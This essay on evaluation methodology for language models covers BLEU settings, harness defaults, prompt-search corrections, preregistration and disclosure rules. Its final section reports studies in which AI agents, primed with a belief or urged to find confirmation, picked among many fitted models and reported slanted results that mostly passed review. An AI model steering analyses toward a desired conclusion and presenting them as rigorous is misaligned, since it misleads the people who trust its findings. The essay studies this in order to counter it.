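Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale. In *Replicator Degrees of Freedom Allow Publication of Misleading Failures to Replicate* (2019), Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien examined a dispute about whether asking people about "being a voter" rather than "voting" makes them more likely to vote. They showed that common choices in the design and analysis of a replication could make the effect seem absent when the data supported it. Bryan co-wrote the original study and so had an interest in defending it, but their argument does not depend on who was right about voting.

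Researchers who retest language models have the same freedom. A critic can easily miss a real improvement by using a test as small as AIME'24 or a prompt that suits the model poorly. Bryan and colleagues warned that preregistration does not adequately solve this problem, because a researcher can commit in advance to a test that has little chance of detecting the effect.

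## Preregistration, fixed protocols and disclosure

Machine translation researchers had to deal with hidden evaluation choices long before chatbots. Since 2002 their standard score has been BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human reference:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of single words in the machine's output that also appear in the reference, p2 is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference.

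The formula doesn't specify what counts as a word. Suppose the output is "A 25-year-old man left" and the reference is "The 25-year-old woman left". Software that treats "25-year-old" as one word finds matches for two of the output's four words, so p1 is 50 percent. Software that splits it at the hyphens and counts each hyphen as a word finds matches for six of eight, so p1 is 75 percent.

Authors seldom reported which word-splitting rule they had used to compute BLEU scores. Post (2018) found in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that switching between common settings could change the score by up to 1.8 points, more than many published gains. Post also released sacreBLEU, a program that applies its own word-splitting rules and prints a line of settings for authors to copy into their papers.

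Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined the evaluations in 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. More and more authors were drawing conclusions from differences in BLEU alone, without significance tests or human judges. Recent authors also tended to copy rivals' scores from earlier papers without checking that the scores were comparable. Tools like sacreBLEU were still far from standard practice. SacreBLEU calculates BLEU consistently, but this makes scores comparable only when both sides of a comparison use it, and an author who copies an old score cannot control how it was calculated.

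### Fixed protocols

A shared protocol goes further than sacreBLEU because it fixes the whole procedure. The best-known example for language models is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the EleutherAI software used for the disputed MMLU scores of 2023. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describe it as neutral about which benchmarks to run but opinionated about how to run them. Each task comes with default settings, so researchers can cite the task and the software version instead of describing every detail.

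The harness's developers rank the sources they use to choose its defaults. If the people who train language models agree on a procedure, the developers adopt it. Otherwise, they turn to the benchmark's official code, then to any agreement among people who evaluate models, and finally to their own preference among the common versions. They say they put model trainers first because trainers are hard to persuade, often keep their models private so that others have to copy their methods, and usually learn first how to test new systems. These reasons are good if the aim is comparable scores, but the ranking also lets companies with a stake in the results set the test conditions.

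Any single default favours some models. Biderman and colleagues scored five models under two common formats. On ARC-Challenge, one format leaves the answer options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the full answers, while the other lists lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. On MMLU, both formats list the options, but one compares the probabilities of the full answers and the other compares those of the letters.

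| Model | ARC, options hidden | ARC, letters | MMLU, full answers | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

The ranking of models hardly changes in these results, although the paper uses them to argue that the prompt affects rankings. Only GPT-NeoX and Falcon swap places, on ARC, and their 0.7-point gap with letters is well within the margin of error. The gaps between models change much more. Mixtral leads GPT-NeoX by 19 points in one ARC format and by 55 in the other, so the choice of protocol greatly affects how much progress the field seems to have made.

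A shared protocol can also lead everyone to the same mistake. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4 percent when the answer options were hidden and 26.5 percent, about chance, when they were shown with letters. Biderman and colleagues suggest that if the lettered format had been standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless. A second laboratory following the same protocol would have confirmed the result.

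OLMES, a protocol from the Allen Institute for AI, partly avoids this problem. It fixes the worked examples and the prompt wording, but tests each model both with and without lettered options and counts the better score. Under a rule like this, GPT-NeoX would get 38.0 percent on ARC-Challenge and Mixtral 81.3 percent. Taking the better of two scores inflates the result slightly through chance, by about half a point if the two formats suit a model equally well and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This small bias is worth accepting because the rule avoids mistaking a model's unfamiliarity with a format for a lack of knowledge.

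Fixed protocols have two further limits. First, developers can train models to suit the protocol. According to Biderman and colleagues, some people adapted their models to the exact separators that the Open LLM Leaderboard's software put between parts of a prompt. Second, many companies do not release the probabilities that likelihood scoring requires, so outsiders cannot run some standard protocols on those companies' models.

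### Many configurations instead of one

Researchers can run many configurations instead of agreeing on one. In what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, they list every defensible choice, run all the combinations and publish the whole range of results. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a particular prompt or scoring rule.

Running hundreds of configurations can be expensive, but not every choice requires new answers from the model. A team that saves the outputs can change the rules for extracting answers, drop disputed questions or reweight the subjects at almost no extra expense. Changing the prompt, option order or temperature requires new outputs.

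A random sample of configurations may be enough to estimate the average score. If scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 20 randomly chosen ones has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The sample gives a much poorer estimate of the best and worst scores.

A method called PromptEval saves more testing by running each prompt on only some of the questions and estimating the remaining results with a statistical model. Zhang and colleagues, who studied automated prompt search and developed a correction for it, tried PromptEval on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. With a fifth of the prompt and question combinations, its average estimate of the best prompt's score was within half a point of the result from the full set. The estimate was about 6 points too low with a tenth of the combinations and about 10 points too low with a twentieth.

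A team that reports a complete grid still chooses which configurations go into it, and can add ones that suit its own model or leave out ones that don't. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* makes this objection to robustness checks in general, because the choice of checks is itself a researcher degree of freedom. Including every configuration doesn't solve the problem either. In Parupudi's grid of 26 configurations, the two with likelihood scoring and hidden options were poor tests of a chat model, and an average would have given them the same weight as the rest.

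### What error bars cover

Error bars take much less work than a grid. The Language Model Evaluation Harness prints a standard error beside each score by default, so a researcher only has to copy one more number. Miller's 2024 guide explains how to calculate standard errors correctly, and two of its recommendations often change the conclusion.

One is to compare two models question by question. If each model's score has standard error s, and their results on individual questions have correlation ρ, the difference between the scores has standard error

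s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With 500 questions and 70 percent accuracy, each model's score has a standard error of 2.05 points. A test that treats the two scores as independent requires a lead of 5.7 points for significance at the .05 level. If the two models' per-question results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test requires a lead of only 4.0 points, so it can detect real improvements that the unpaired test would miss.

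The other recommendation, to allow for related questions when calculating the standard error, makes the test stricter. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands it may get them all wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that this adjustment could more than triple the standard error on some benchmarks.

All of this concerns data noise, which is what the harness's default error bars measure. Prediction noise can change a comparison too. Biderman and colleagues reproduce GPQA results for OpenAI and Anthropic models in which comparing a single run of each model gives a different impression from comparing confidence intervals over ten runs.

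Neither kind of error bar accounts for the choice of configuration. In the 500-question example, suppose accuracy also varies between defensible configurations with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a score from one configuration is used to estimate the model's average accuracy over all of them, its total standard error is 3.6 points, compared with the reported 2.05. With 50,000 questions, the reported standard error would fall to 0.2 points, but the total would fall only to 3.0. Messing found the same problem in simulations.

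### Correcting a score after a prompt search

Standard error bars also assume that the researcher chose the model and prompt before seeing the results. Automated prompt search violates this assumption. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction called SIREN, which works as follows:

1. Let the search finish, and freeze the shortlist of prompts it produced.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
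3. Measure each prompt's accuracy on the scoring half and turn the results into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Apply those weights to the prompts' accuracies on the held-out half, which gives one weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly giving the questions random weights, without rerunning the search.

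Each question can affect the result twice, once by helping to choose the prompts and once by testing them, and the method's last step accounts for both effects. This is more thorough than the bootstrap that Xu and colleagues used on leaderboards, but both methods resample only questions.

The weights need a closer look. For a prompt with accuracy s_k on the scoring half, the weight is

exp(s_k/τ) / (sum of exp(s_j/τ) over all the prompts)

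where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt. The experiments used τ = 1. Because accuracies lie between 0 and 1, that makes the weights nearly equal. With two prompts at 40 and 30 percent accuracy, the better one gets a weight of 52.5 percent and the worse one 47.5. SIREN then reports something close to the average accuracy of the shortlist.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions with two search programs, and found that the winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. But they measured this excess against the performance of a softly weighted shortlist of prompts, while a developer who plans to use the winning prompt wants to know how well that prompt will do. In a separate check, they compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The plain winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average, against 0.24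 for SIREN. Most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore came from the difference between a good prompt and a typical one, not from luck.

The winner's curse was small partly because every method in the comparison used questions held out from the search. The experiment doesn't test the worse practice of reporting the score on the search questions. A team can avoid that practice without SIREN by testing its final prompt once on unused questions, just as the Arena collects fresh votes after a private test. SIREN's particular advantage is its confidence intervals. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 89.8 percent of the time when the method always picked the top prompt, compared with 93.7 to 96.0 percent with soft weights.

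SIREN treats the finished search as given, so if a team runs the whole search five times and publishes the best outcome, the interval does not account for the other four searches.

### Preregistration

In preregistration, a researcher records the hypotheses, tests and analysis choices in a public registry before seeing any results, so readers can distinguish the planned analysis from anything added later. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) noted that preregistration was increasingly common in medicine and psychology but that NLP researchers rarely discussed it. They drafted preregistration questions for different kinds of study and also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before anyone knows the results. If a journal accepts the paper at that stage, the author has less reason to search for a better score.

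There are three main objections to preregistration. The first is that much research on language models is exploratory, and a researcher who investigates a strange failure after noticing it in a model's outputs could not have written the plan in advance. Such work should be labelled exploratory, but claims that one method beats another should not be exempt. Public test sets are a more serious difficulty. A psychologist can preregister before any participant arrives, but a researcher can run a public benchmark twenty times before filing a plan. Enforcement is also weak, because a researcher can register several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the registry OSF makes plans public after a delay, but neither can detect experiments run before registration.

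### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

In June 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposed a way around the second objection for studies that use a model to label data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings and tests, along with a precise rule for which future models qualify. The confirmatory analysis uses the first qualifying model released after registration, so the researcher cannot search for a favourable prompt on that model before registering.

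The paper's experiment used two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero and counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3 percent as AI. In the other, models compared pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs, and choosing it at least 53 percent of the time counted as a manipulation.

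The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On the reviews, 17 of 23 successful manipulations (74 percent) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73 percent) on the diaries. The researchers registered their plan for a further test in March 2026 and ran it on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released after that. Only one of seven manipulations recurred.

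Most of the 44 successful diary manipulations probably succeeded by chance. With 100 answers, the paper's own significance test requires 59 percent, and only two of the 44 reached it. The 44 make up 24 percent of the 184 usable diary results in the results table. If success with one model had no bearing on success with the next, about 76 percent of the manipulations would fail to recur, slightly more than actually did. Testing on a fresh set of diaries might have revealed the chance successes just as well as testing on a new model.

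The reviews provide better evidence that some manipulations carry over from one model to the next. Only 12 percent of the 197 usable results for the reviews crossed the threshold, so about 88 percent of the manipulations would have failed on the next model by chance alone, but only 74 percent did. Some configurations evidently pushed successive models in the same direction. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13 percent of the human reviews as AI when it received ten at a time.

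The case for the protocol doesn't depend on these rates. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result, so a public commitment would help a reader who suspects a search across configurations, but waiting for a better model would not. The protocol also adds only a short delay, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day during the study period.

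For capability benchmarks, preregistration works better when the questions do not exist yet. A team that claims its training method improves mathematical reasoning could register the model, prompt, temperature and number of runs before the next AIME competition. The competition would still provide only thirty problems, so the team would need several competitions or a larger set of new questions.

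### Six disclosure rules for a benchmark paper

Disclosure is less restrictive than preregistration, because researchers may make any choice as long as they report it. The six requirements that Simmons and colleagues proposed for psychologists in 2011 translate quite directly to language model evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and turns their concerns into a checklist of 22 questions for authors. The last column of the table gives the checklist question nearest to each requirement.

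| Simmons and colleagues | Rule for a benchmark paper | Nearest question from Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when to stop collecting data before starting, and report the rule | Fix the number of questions and runs in advance, and report any added later | None |
| Collect at least 20 observations per group, or justify fewer | Use enough questions and seeds to detect the claimed gain, or explain why that was impossible | How did you justify sample size and statistical power? |
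| List all variables collected | List every benchmark and metric you ran, including those missing from the results | How did you justify the choice of metrics? |
| Report all experimental conditions, including failed ones | Report how many variants, prompts and configurations you tried, with their scores | Do ranking claims survive other evaluation choices? |
| If you exclude observations, also give the result with them | If you remove faulty questions or unreadable answers, also give the score with them | How did you handle errors in the reference answers? |
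| If you adjust for another variable, also give the result without the adjustment | If you use a special prompt or repair the answers' format, also give the score without it | Do baselines and controls support a fair comparison? |

The psychologists' six rules require authors to report particular numbers, which reveal a search through many variants. An author can answer most of the checklist's questions with a paragraph of justification and never mention that there were 27 variants. But a transparent account of a bad benchmark would satisfy all six rules, because they miss problems that the checklist covers, such as whether the benchmark measures the intended ability and whether the test questions leaked into the training data.

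Conferences already require some disclosure. Dhar and colleagues compared their 22 concerns with the forms that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two leading conferences, and found that ACL's form addresses eight of them and NeurIPS's addresses six. Neither form addresses leaderboard practices or the design of comparisons between models. Dhar and colleagues offer their own checklist as an aid to reflection and have not tested whether it improves papers.

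A form alone may not produce informative disclosure. NeurIPS asks authors whether their abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions. Zhang and colleagues answered yes, writing that the claims "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Their abstract warns that winners' scores can be optimistic, but it does not mention the fresh-data check in which those scores were about as accurate as SIREN's. Their answer restates the question, and the form does not require more. Authors would find it harder to answer a request for a number, such as how many configurations they tried, without giving information.

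### AI agents as analysts

Rules that require researchers to report how many attempts they made become more important as attempts become easier to make. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a dataset and a research question and had them carry out the whole analysis, from choosing variables and fitting statistical models to writing a report. The data came from social science, health and other fields rather than benchmark scores, but the agents faced the same kind of choices as someone evaluating a language model.

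Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They used a short paragraph to assign each agent one of two opposing beliefs, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

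Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions about immigration. The gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real connection. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents searched. The final choice of a model widened the gap further.

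A reader of the finished reports would seldom have noticed anything wrong. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86 percent). In a sample of 40 analyses, at least two of the three human reviewers approved 31, although the reviewers often disagreed with one another. Each analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three other datasets and found a smaller effect of belief. Describing the hypothesis to an agent as plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly, while encouraging the agent to look for supporting evidence changed them much more. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told it was implausible and agents urged to search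 aggressively for confirmation. The studies' results may differ because Miao's agents all had to try a hundred models, which gave even a mild preference many chances to influence the outcome.

An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57 percent of the analyses from the most aggressive condition and 23 percent from the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The auditor could see every command the agent had run, which a journal's reviewers normally cannot.

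That record is what makes agents useful against the problem as well. A human analyst rarely writes down every model they tried and abandoned, whereas software can log all of them. Miao and colleagues used 4,392 logged analyses of the immigration question, all approved by the AI reviewer, to calculate what they call an m-value. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

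An m-value describes how unusual a result is among other reasonable analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value takes the analysis as fixed. One human team's estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, which is highly significant by the usual test, but its m-value was 0.03 because very few of the agents' analyses had produced a result as extreme.

Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected from typical analyses. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use a wider range of methods than agents do, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried. The m-value also depends on which beliefs the researchers give the agents and in what proportions, so anyone who publishes one has to disclose those choices too.

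Sorting thousands of analyses requires a list of the choices made in them, and a list drawn up in advance will miss some. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the prepared categories. Their software instead builds the list from the agents' code and marks decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report. In a benchmark paper, an example would be an unmentioned rule for discarding unreadable answers.

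The same agents can make it cheaper both to search dishonestly for a favorable result and to run an honest multiverse analysis. The full reference set for the immigration question cost about $100, while the original human study needed dozens of research teams. For a benchmark, an agent could try hundreds of scoring rules on saved outputs for a similar sum, although new prompts would add the cost of running the tested model. Bertran and colleagues therefore want authors who use AI analysts to publish the full range of results and the exact prompts they gave the agents. But authors can still delete the logs of runs they disliked. Reviewers could address this by having their own agents sample the possible analyses of the authors' data and question, so that the authors don't choose which runs to keep.
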